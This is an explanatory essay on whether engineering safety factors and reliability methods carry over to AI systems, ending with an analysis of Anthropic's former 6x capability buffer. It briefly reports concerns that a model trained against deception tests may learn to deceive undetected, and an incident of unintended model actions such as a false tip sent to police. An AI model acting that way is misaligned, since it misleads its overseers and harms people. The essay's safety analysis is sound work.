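# Whether Engineering Safety Factors Transfer to AI Systems

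## What is a safety factor, and what must be known to set one?

A safety factor is the ratio of a system's capacity to the load that its designers expect it to bear. Engineers use such factors to make bridges, buildings and machines stronger than the expected load requires. People have probably always built in spare strength, but they began putting a number on it in the 19th century. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the earliest recorded use of the term to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics, and adds that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Building codes now prescribe systems of factors. Toxicologists divide test doses by similar numbers, and some AI safety policies apply the idea as a "buffer" between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. Whether it is sound to apply the idea to AI depends on what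 people must know before they can infer anything about safety from a figure such as 1.5 or 2.

### Load, capacity and limit state

When a steel beam holds up a floor, the load is the force that the floor and everything on it exert on the beam, and the capacity is the greatest force the beam can bear. Engineers measure both in kilonewtons (10 kilonewtons is roughly the weight of one tonne). If the beam can bear 300 kilonewtons and the expected load is 200, the safety factor is 300/200, or 1.5, and the safety margin is the difference, 100 kilonewtons. Some fields use a margin instead of a ratio. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart.

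A floor can fail to bear a load by collapsing or by sagging so far that the doors no longer close. Engineers call the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour a limit state. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes it as a function that is positive while the structure meets the requirement and negative once it has failed. For the beam, that function is capacity minus load. A beam may be far from collapse but close to sagging too much, so it has a different safety factor for each limit state. Hansson likewise notes that an engineer may use one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading.

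TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Design* starts from the case where engineers know load and capacity exactly, in which case an object with a safety factor above 1 never fails. Engineers need a margin above 1 only because there are things they don't know.

### Partial factors

Beams vary in strength and floors vary in load, so modern codes replace the single overall factor with partial factors, which engineers apply separately to loads and strengths. They start from deliberately pessimistic "characteristic" values. According to *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007), a characteristic strength is often one that only 5% of specimens fall below, and a characteristic load is often one that is exceeded only 5% of the time. The engineer then divides the strength by its partial factor and multiplies the load by its own. *Reliability-based verification of limit states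 for geotechnical structures* (van Den Eijnden, Knuuti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this procedure for the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. The design passes if the increased load does not exceed the reduced strength.

Suppose that the beam's capacity follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 300 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 30, and the load follows one with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The characteristic strength is then about 251 kilonewtons and the characteristic load about 233. *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025) gives factors of 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as people and snow. If the whole load is variable, the design load is 233 × 1.5, or about 349 kilonewtons, and the beam fails the check because this is well above its characteristic strength of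 251. The beam would just pass if the factor of 1.5 were applied to the mean load instead and the result compared with the mean capacity, since 200 × 1.5 is 300.

Separate factors also let code writers require a larger margin where uncertainty is greater. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists a factor of 1.00 for the yield strength of steel, which varies by about 5% around its mean, and 1.30 for timber, which varies by about 20%. But the factors match this variation only loosely, since concrete in compression has a factor of 1.50 although its strength varies by only about 10%. Engineers' formulas for the capacity of concrete are somewhat less accurate than those for timber, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

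### The reliability index

In reliability-based design, engineers work with the probability of failure itself. Failure occurs when capacity R falls below load S. If R and S are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them is normally distributed too, and the probability of failure depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the mean gap and zero. That number is the reliability index, usually written β:

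β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

For the beam, the mean gap is 100 and its standard deviation is √(900 + 400), or about 36. The index is 2.77, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.3%. If the steel and the floor loads were both twice as variable, the factor would still be 1.5, because the means are unchanged. But the index would drop to 1.39 and the failure probability would rise to about 8%.

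| Case | Mean capacity | Mean load | Standard deviations | Safety factor | Index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beam | 300 | 200 | 30 and 20 | 1.50 | 2.77 | 0.3% |
| Twice the variability | 300 | 200 | 60 and 40 | 1.50 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Original variability, index of 3.8 | 337 | 200 | 30 and 20 | 1.69 | 3.80 | 0.007% |
| Twice the variability, index of 3.8 | 474 | 200 | 60 and 40 | 2.37 | 3.80 | 0.007% |

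The engineer Alfred Freudenthal argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) that the safety factor is really a statistical distribution, because load and capacity both vary and so does their ratio. A single value can mark the middle of that distribution but has no other engineering significance. Freudenthal wanted to replace the single-valued factor with the probability of failure.

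The central target in the current Eurocode is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, though Formichi notes that each country's authorities may choose their own. The last two rows of the table show that, to reach 3.8, the beam needs a safety factor of about 1.7 with the original variability and about 2.4 with twice the variability.

Engineers can calculate partial factors from such a target. In the simple method that Vrouwenvelder describes, the design strength is the mean multiplied by (1 − αβV), where V is the standard deviation divided by the mean and α measures how much the variation in strength contributes to the total uncertainty. The characteristic strength is the mean multiplied by (1 − 1.64V), and the partial factor is the characteristic strength divided by the design strength. With β at 3.8 and α at 0.8, the factor is 1.20 when V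 is 10% and 1.71 when V is 20%. The method depends on Vrouwenvelder's first assumption, that strength and load are independent and their distributions are known.

In practice the link between factor and probability is much rougher. Köhler and colleagues calculated the index for 810 design situations that all used the Eurocode's standard factors. The weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in a million. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also reports a wide scatter, and the share of designs below the target is too large to neglect. Freudenthal's complaint therefore still applies, even to a modern code whose factors have a probabilistic rationale.

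Köhler and colleagues found that separate factors for wind, snow and other variable loads would cut the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24. The factor for snow would rise from 1.50 to 2.35. Formichi, who chairs the committee in charge of the code, gives three reasons for caution about such a large increase: its theoretical basis is open to question, the economic consequences could be large, and the track record of existing structures doesn't show an urgent need for change.

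Structural engineers mostly treat the calculated probability of failure as a degree of belief, not a forecast of how often buildings fall down, so they compare the resulting recommendations with methods that have worked in the past. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues report that, leaving gross human errors aside, structures generally fail less often than the models predict. They attribute this to "hidden safety". For example, designers round dimensions up and usually ignore the extra strength that steel gains after it begins to yield.

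### Dangers without probabilities

Freudenthal's proposal does not account for dangers to which nobody can assign a probability. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that such dangers make safety factors indispensable. They regard probabilistic risk assessment and safety factors as complementary. Risk assessment helps engineers set priorities and judge the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure.

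Hansson's earlier paper supplies much of the reasoning. According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure:

- higher loads than the designers foresaw
- worse material than they foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- failure mechanisms that may be unknown
- human error, for example in the design.

Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, but data tend to be scarce at the extremes, where they matter most. Tests on a material therefore often cannot distinguish between two distributions that agree in the middle but differ greatly there. The other items on the list are doubts about the calculation itself, and Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

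This qualifies the common claim that safety factors cover only known failure modes but does not refute it, since Hansson also writes that a factor typically protects against one particular mechanism. The two statements are compatible if spare strength against a known mechanism sometimes helps against an unknown one. A beam with twice the strength it needs will survive unpredicted corrosion if the corrosion removes less than half of its strength. The extra strength will not help if the ground under the building gives way.

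The factors in modern codes are also meant to cover less than Hansson's list suggests. Formichi points out that the Eurocode makes no allowance for gross human errors. The target indices in *Target Reliability*, guidance from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, exclude failures caused by human error or ignorance. Engineers deal with errors through design checks, supervision and inspection. Vrouwenvelder's answer to unforeseen events is robustness, which means arranging a structure so that local damage, whatever its cause, does not spread into total collapse. Spare strength probably gives some protection against the unknown, but nobody can say how much, and structural engineers do not rely on it alone.

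### Safety factors in toxicology

Engineers have a well-tested physical theory of how the beam behaves. Toxicologists often have no comparable model of how a chemical harms the human body, and they cannot ethically experiment on people to find the harmful dose. They still set safety factors, which they usually call uncertainty factors.

Clausen and Cantwell describe how toxicologists set a reference dose for people. They start with the highest dose at which test animals show no adverse effect. They commonly divide it by 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. If that highest dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats, the reference dose for people is 0.5. Toxicologists may also apply a divisor for using a short study to judge long-term exposure, another of up to 100 for gaps in the data,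 and a third left to expert judgement. The reference dose is one that is "unlikely" to put people at "appreciable" risk. Clausen and Cantwell observe that both words involve a value judgement as well as a finding.

Here the dose corresponds to the load, and the highest harmless dose to the capacity. The factors used here also have the weakness that Freudenthal saw in structural factors. Clausen and Cantwell give the example of a hypothetical substance that blinds rats. The highest dose with no observed harm in rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by 10 to allow for species differences gives 0.4 as a safe dose for people. They then suppose that statistical analysis puts the highest harmless dose for rats between 2 and 7.3, and finds people between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, each with 95% confidence. The highest harmless dose for people then lies between 2/13, or about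 0.15, and 7.3/0.22, or about 33, with at least 90% confidence.

The dose allowed by the rule is therefore more than twice the bottom of the range. With poorer data the range would be wider, but the factor would still be 10. Dividing by the second 10 would lower the dose to 0.04, but that factor is meant to protect unusually sensitive people, so it can't be relied on to cover an error about the difference between rats and humans as well. A factor of 10 is also not always cautious enough. Clausen and Cantwell note that better knowledge could justify a larger factor if people turned out to be far more sensitive than the animals.

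The procedure also assumes that a smaller dose never carries a higher probability of harm than a larger one, which Clausen and Cantwell call a monotonicity assumption. If this is false, dividing a dose by 100 could increase the probability of harm. Clausen and Cantwell acknowledge that the assumption is controversial, because toxicologists debate whether some substances cause more of a particular harm at a low dose than at a higher one.

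Structural engineers meet a mild version of this problem. Weight on the overhanging end of a beam can reduce bending in the main span, so adding load in one place can make another safer. The Eurocode has a separate factor of 1.00 for permanent loads that help. In one of Formichi's examples, using 1.00 for the helpful weight and 1.35 for the harmful weight gives a design bending moment 68% higher than using 1.35 for both. Engineers can choose between the factors because a structural model shows whether each load helps or harms. A toxicologist with only a few test doses may have no comparable model.

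Clausen and Cantwell defend using these rules, even though statistics can show them to be too generous, because regulators often have to decide whether a dose is acceptable before the evidence is good enough. The harm may be too rare to observe, or too hard to trace to one cause. The factor is then a policy decision about how to guess, and any statement that a dose is "sufficiently safe" is provisional. They add that long use can give a factor some support. People adjust it over the years, presumably in response to events and new research, and the result may be sensible even where nobody remembers the reasons. This is a fair defence of an old rule in a settled field, but it doesn't apply to a new factor in a new field.

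### Five conditions for a meaningful factor

The practice of the two fields suggests five conditions that must hold before a safety factor is meaningful, though none of these works sets them out in a single list. A full understanding of the mechanism is not one of them, since toxicologists often set safety factors without it.

1. Load and capacity lie on a common scale. The beam has kilonewtons on both sides of the ratio, and the chemical has milligrams per kilogram. Without a shared unit there is nothing to divide.

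2. Someone has stated the limit state. A factor against collapse gives no assurance about sagging, and a dose that is harmless to the eyes may still damage the liver.

3. Risk rises steadily along the scale. Moving away from the limit must make harm less likely, or at least no more likely. Where that fails, people need a model that tells them where it fails.

4. There is a record of outcomes against which to calibrate the factor. Structural engineers have a great many standing buildings and some fallen ones. Toxicologists have a thinner record at low doses, which is one reason to treat their factors as provisional.

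5. Conditions stay stable. CEN's *Eurocode* (2023), the text of the European standard, contains the explicit assumption that owners will maintain a structure and use it as its designers intended. Toxicologists add a further divisor when they must judge years of exposure from a 90-day study. If the owner of an office building fills one floor with paper archives, the factor on the original drawings no longer describes that floor.

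## Do AI failures resemble the failures that safety factors guard against?

A beam collapses when it is too weak for its load, so extra strength makes collapse less likely. Whether a similar margin would protect an AI system depends on how AI systems fail. Safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, that AI researchers have applied techniques designed for hardware to systems that fail for different reasons. She never mentions safety factors or safety margins, but it is reasonable to infer that her argument applies to them, because they and the hardware techniques both rely on knowing how physical parts fail.

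### Random and systematic failures

One technique Khlaaf criticises is failure modes and effects analysis. As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, engineers start from the known ways each component can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. For a syringe pump, they might ask whether a sticking valve could lead to the wrong dose.

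Khlaaf points out that such techniques suit parts with a clear function and random failures. A manufacturer can run a thousand relays until they break and calculate the mean time between failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will break, but the average is stable enough to plan around. Even for hardware, the analysis misses failures caused by interactions between parts.

Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a flaw in the design or specification rather than from wear. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two processes wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Suppose an account holds £100 and two processes each add £10. If both read the balance before either has updated it, both write £110 and one deposit is lost. Every copy of the program has this flaw, and only a change to the design removes it.

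Developers of safety-critical software therefore rely on careful construction instead of counting breakages. They use more rigorous methods when the danger is greater, including comprehensive testing and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). These methods assume that people can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. Khlaaf's main point is that machine learning breaks this assumption, because a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Developers choose the training data and the learning procedure, but the training process sets the millions or billions of numbers that produce the model's behaviour. Error-free training code can still produce a model that behaves dangerously. On this argument, developers can neither count a model's failures like those of worn relays nor rule them out by building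 the model carefully.

Software receives varied inputs, so its failures can look random from outside, and testers can measure how often they occur. If testers put 10,000 questions to a model and get 5 harmful answers, the failure rate is 0.05%. But that rate depends on the questions as well as the model. A user who finds a phrasing that nearly always produces a harmful answer will see a failure rate close to 100% from the same model. A relay's failure rate also depends on conditions such as heat, but engineers know which conditions matter and can test for them.

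Very low failure rates are also hard to confirm by testing. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Showing by testing alone that an airliner's system fails catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of tests, or more than 110,000 years.

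Aviation engineers avoid this because they already have good reason to think the system contains no dangerous faults. If they are 95% confident of that, 10,000 hours without failure can support a forecast of about 100,000 more failure-free hours. That may be enough for the first year of service, which supplies evidence for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that this reasoning may not apply to AI components, since the initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works.

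### Why extra strength does not correct a design flaw

If the true load on a floor is 20% higher than the engineers calculated, a safety factor of 1.5 covers the mistake. This error is also systematic, because every floor built from the same drawings shares it. Safety factors can therefore protect against some design errors, as Hansson's list of their purposes implies. They do so when extra strength can make up for the error.

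Extra capacity would not have prevented the lost bank deposit, because the flaw would remain on a computer twice as fast. Duplication doesn't help either if the copies share the flaw. If two cooling pumps each fail on 1 occasion in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 occasion in a million. But if both run the same faulty control program, they can fail together whenever the fault is triggered, which may be as often as one pump would fail alone. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure. A second program, developed separately, should help, but Bloomfield and Rushby note in another paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), that it is very difficult to quantify by how much.

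It is unclear what a developer would multiply to give an AI model spare strength. More training data or computing power may make the model better at its tasks, including harmful ones. Some AI policies instead keep a model's measured capability below a threshold, which provides a measurable quantity to which a margin can apply. But that margin does not correct a flaw in what the model has learned to do with its capabilities.

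### General models and operational design domains

Systems are also safe only under certain conditions. Makers of self-driving cars state these conditions in an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf observes that general models such as GPT-3 and Claude had no such domain. She calls evaluating their safety "intractable" because they have so many applications, each with its own risks.

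She compares this with type certification in aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle for every use. She concludes that insisting on evaluating a general model for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive and contrary to established practice.

Other industries do assess some components separately. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies engines and propellers as well as whole aeroplanes, though it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Carmakers' standards allow a supplier to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult even for a flat electric motor, because the supplier has to analyse every arrangement, such as a motor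 for each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A general language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Khlaaf's remedy is to assess each application within a stated domain. Assessors describe the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. They search the combinations of these for hazards and rate each hazard by severity and frequency. Then they propose safeguards and rate the hazards again, repeating until no undesirable risk remains. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data do not properly represent such skin. She rates the severity of this hazard as "critical" and its frequency as "probable".

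Khlaaf still recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. She also sees a place for failure modes and effects analysis in checking hardware components, but objects to using it on learned behaviour.

However, Khlaaf puts estimating likelihoods beyond the scope of her paper, so the "probable" rating in the example isn't based on a calculation. For a narrow application, assessors could probably estimate the likelihoods themselves. A hospital could run the classifier on several thousand images with known diagnoses and measure how many cancers it misses for each skin tone. If doctors need it to find 90% of cancers, the hospital could require 95% in the test. That would provide a real margin for as long as the patients and cameras resembled those in the test.

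A public chatbot is much harder to treat this way, because its developer can specify a domain but users decide what to ask. Unless something keeps users within that domain, an assessment of the intended uses does not cover the actual ones.

### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby give a fuller account of what engineers do before they trust a critical system. They divide the process into eight simplified steps, which for an aircraft's autopilot would run roughly as follows:

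1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how they fail.
2. State what the autopilot must do, such as keep the aircraft within a certain range of altitude.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Set safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates and a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
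5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safety measures themselves create.
6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Assemble a safety case, which argues from the evidence that all of this is enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 6 and 7 difficult for AI systems in general, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system will operate in a particular instance. Foundation models, the general models that other companies build into their products, also complicate steps 1 to 5. Their developers don't know what the products will be, so the companies building them have to carry out those steps. Step 8 relies on all the others, so it presumably has the same gaps.

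Aviation's record suggests that the gaps in steps 1 to 5 matter most. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in step 7. Investigators have attributed all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes as a result of mistakes in earlier steps. For example, a stronger wing would not have prevented the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, because the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

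### Worst cases and outer limits

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI could be usable before anyone understands how it works internally. They suggest two methods from the nuclear industry that reduce how much engineers need to understand.

One way engineers deal with an endless variety of possible events is to define "design basis events", justified worst cases that stand in for the rest. The designers of a nuclear plant might choose the largest credible tsunami. If its height is 10 metres, a sea wall of 12.5 metres has a safety factor of 1.25 against being overtopped. The designers don't have to predict individual waves, because a wall that is high enough for the largest wave is high enough for smaller ones.

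Requests to a chatbot have no such order, so nobody can pick out the largest credible request and conclude that a model that handles it safely will handle all the others safely. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt how far the method extends, because events vary along many dimensions and developers of AI applications may struggle to list enough of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers can systematically identify risks that have no precedent, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier system.

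The other method is to define the region in which a system operates safely and keep the system within it. A nuclear reactor's protection system relies on a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, instead of a detailed picture of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. A simple, separate system called a guard enforces the limits.

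A physical limit on what an AI system can cause can restore a measurable load. Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant whose main vessel can bear a pressure of 30 bar. If a mechanical relief valve opens at 20 bar and releases gas fast enough to stop any further rise, the vessel has a safety factor of 1.5 against bursting. The factor holds whatever the AI system does, as long as it can't disable the valve or weaken the vessel. But the load and capacity belong to the vessel, and engineers can set the limit without modelling the AI system because they have a good model of the plant, including how its vessel would burst.

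Guards are harder to build when danger can't be measured directly. To stop a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles, a guard must first detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this usually requires machine learning too. They propose layers of guards, with simpler, conventionally engineered ones at the bottom. For a chatbot, the guard might have to determine whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon. No simple measurement can determine that, so the guard would probably be another learned model with systematic failures of its own. A developer can more easily cap an AI agent's spending or cut off its network access. Outer limits therefore work best where harm depends on something that people can measure and interrupt.

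### Margins without a predictive model

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes where their margins came from. The engineers knew what a device had to do and under what conditions, and their models firmly predicted that it would work. These models accounted for the probability and consequences of component failures, which usually showed that the device needed margins and redundancy. The engineers also compared the predictions with large amounts of test data, since a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked. Byrnes recalls a component of the Parker Solar Probe that worked in the sun's outer atmosphere, where the team could not test it beforehand.

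On this account, a margin comes from understanding a system, so adding one cannot make up for a lack of understanding. That is a little too strong for safety factors in general, since toxicologists set them without a predictive model of the human body. But toxicologists can measure doses on a common scale and run tests that show harm at some of them. Byrnes is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for instance, found and run an innovative company on its own. Nobody could specify in advance what such a system should do on a given day. He still thinks developers will need the engineers' methods, because some of its mistakes could be irreversible, but he admits that he doesn't know how to apply those methods.

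One commenter on the post suggested that engineers aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. Such a car may be highly reliable on the track but useless at speed in cold rain. To predict how it will behave in the rain, engineers must either test it there or understand it well enough to extrapolate. The commenter's suggestion is sound for a model used only in the conditions it was designed for, as the skin-cancer classifier might be, but it offers much less for a general model that people keep using in new ways.

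In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The reviewer, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and speaks only for himself, similarly complains that AI developers have benchmarks instead of the years or decades of data and detailed causal models that safety engineers usually have for industrial processes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that current assessments do not adequately capture the causes of AI risks.

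The reviewer also places AI on a risk matrix, a chart of likelihood against severity, and concludes that a mature industry would halt work at once. He takes his likelihood of human extinction, 5–10%, from the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. He concedes that this figure covers the whole field, while refinery engineers usually assess one hazard over one year. The survey records opinions, not observed failures, so the review is stronger evidence that the data are missing than of how large the risk is.

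His distinction between evident and hidden failures is more relevant to safety factors. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The reviewer fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, it may learn either to be honest or to deceive without being caught. In the second case, its test results improve but the danger remains, so any safety margin calculated from those results is wrong.

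Failures can also go unnoticed for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions with minimal real-world impact. The company discovered at least one of them more than two months late, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Structural engineers can revise a safety factor after a floor collapses because the collapse is hard to miss, but AI developers can learn this way only from the failures they find.

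## Do the buffers in AI safety policies work as safety factors?

AI developers can't wait for catastrophes to find out how large a safety margin they need, but they can test what a model can do before it does any harm. Some of their safety policies therefore set capability thresholds, at which the developer plans to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the clearest attempt to add a numerical safety factor to such a threshold, but dropped the number a year later.

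### Anthropic's 6x buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capability outstripped its safeguards. But thorough tests are slow, and a model may keep improving while they run, so it could pass the threshold before anyone noticed.

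Anthropic therefore planned tests that would trigger at a level of capability about 6x below the threshold, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computing power and a training method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises 6x. Anthropic would repeat the tests after every 4x increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic said it chose 6x because this was larger than the 4x interval, so training could safely continue during the tests. The number came from the testing schedule, and Anthropic gave no estimate of how wrong the tests might be.

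The tests measured success on tasks, not compute. Anthropic planned to check whether a model was close to being able to copy itself and survive without human help by giving it tasks that would take an expert 2–8 hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in 10 tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the policy. These settings are cautious, since a model with only a 7% chance of success on each try would pass about half the tasks. But Anthropic did not show that such a model was 6x below the threshold rather than 2x or 20x. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

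Anthropic dropped the 6x figure that month. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment of a model after a 4x increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The second trigger used calendar time because the company had no way to measure those improvements. The 4x figure only set when to test. As a separate margin, the company still had to argue that a model was "sufficiently" far below each threshold, with some unquantified headroom in case someone stole or modified it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept both triggers.

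Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, contains no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it uses all the evidence to argue how large each risk is. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic removed the 6x buffer because the science of testing is not yet mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer".

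### Load and capacity in units of compute

Only the 2023 buffer is precise enough to check as a safety factor. In this comparison, the capacity is the capability threshold, and the load is the model's measured capability plus any gains before the next test. The threshold is six times the level that triggers the tests.

Suppose a model scores just below the trigger. Anthropic continues training it and is due to test again when effective compute has risen 4x. Just before that test, the load is 4 and the safety factor is 6/4, or 1.5. Then someone discovers a way of using the model that improves it as much as a 5x increase in training compute would. If the discovery comes straight after the first test, the load is 5 and the model stays below the threshold. If it comes just before the second test, the load is 4 × 5, or 20, more than three times the capacity of 6.

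| Situation | Load | Capacity | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model just below the trigger | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| After 4x more training | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5x improvement, no more training | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 4x more training and 5x improvement | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 5x improvement, with a buffer of only 4x | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

Anthropic tried to allow for such improvements. Its testers were supposed to use the best techniques they knew, so only later discoveries would add to the load. Testing every three months could also catch some of these discoveries, but it wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the model. Multiplying 4 by 5 is also a simplification, because some techniques help larger models more than smaller ones.

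### How large the gains are

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that people apply after a model's main training, such as connecting it to a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. For each technique, they tried to estimate a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some were above 20, although the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. In one case, researchers trained a second model to choose the best of 100 attempted answers to a maths problem. With this help, a small model beat one that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 26.

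A larger gain followed when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 analysis by a research group that studies AI trends, gives a central estimate of about 10x for this gain, with individual estimates from 1x to 100x. Epoch thinks developers most likely used less than 20% more training compute to achieve it. A 10x gain would take a model from just below Anthropic's 2023 trigger to well past the threshold without any further scaling. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that every leading company regularly finds improvements of this kind, usually of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x.

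These figures also show that effective compute is a poor scale. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned scientific papers was worth about 5x more training compute on school maths problems and about 1,700x more on competition problems, though they found some of their own estimates implausibly high. Some gains can't be meaningfully expressed in compute at all, because a model given a program that lets it run code and browse the web can do things that no amount of extra training would let the bare model do. A technique's value in compute depends on the task chosen to measure it, whereas a kilonewton is the same on every floor. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question.

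Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several estimates of about 3x or 4x a year. At those rates, a 6x buffer would last 16 to 20 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. At 60x a year, the buffer would last about five months. Both periods would be shorter in practice, because companies also spend more on compute each year.

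### Measuring the load

Structural engineers deliberately overestimate the load on a structure, whereas capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers may fail to elicit some of its abilities. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound, so a safety factor calculated from it is an upper bound. Anthropic accepted in 2023 that nobody could truly set an upper limit on a model's capabilities. A year later it found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

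More capable models have made this harder. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish a bound. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on background trends and information from Anthropic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too high for the results to be informative.

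As a result, it can be unclear which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Because the measurements could be off by more than 6x, a 6x margin is of little use.

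### Is the threshold in the right place?

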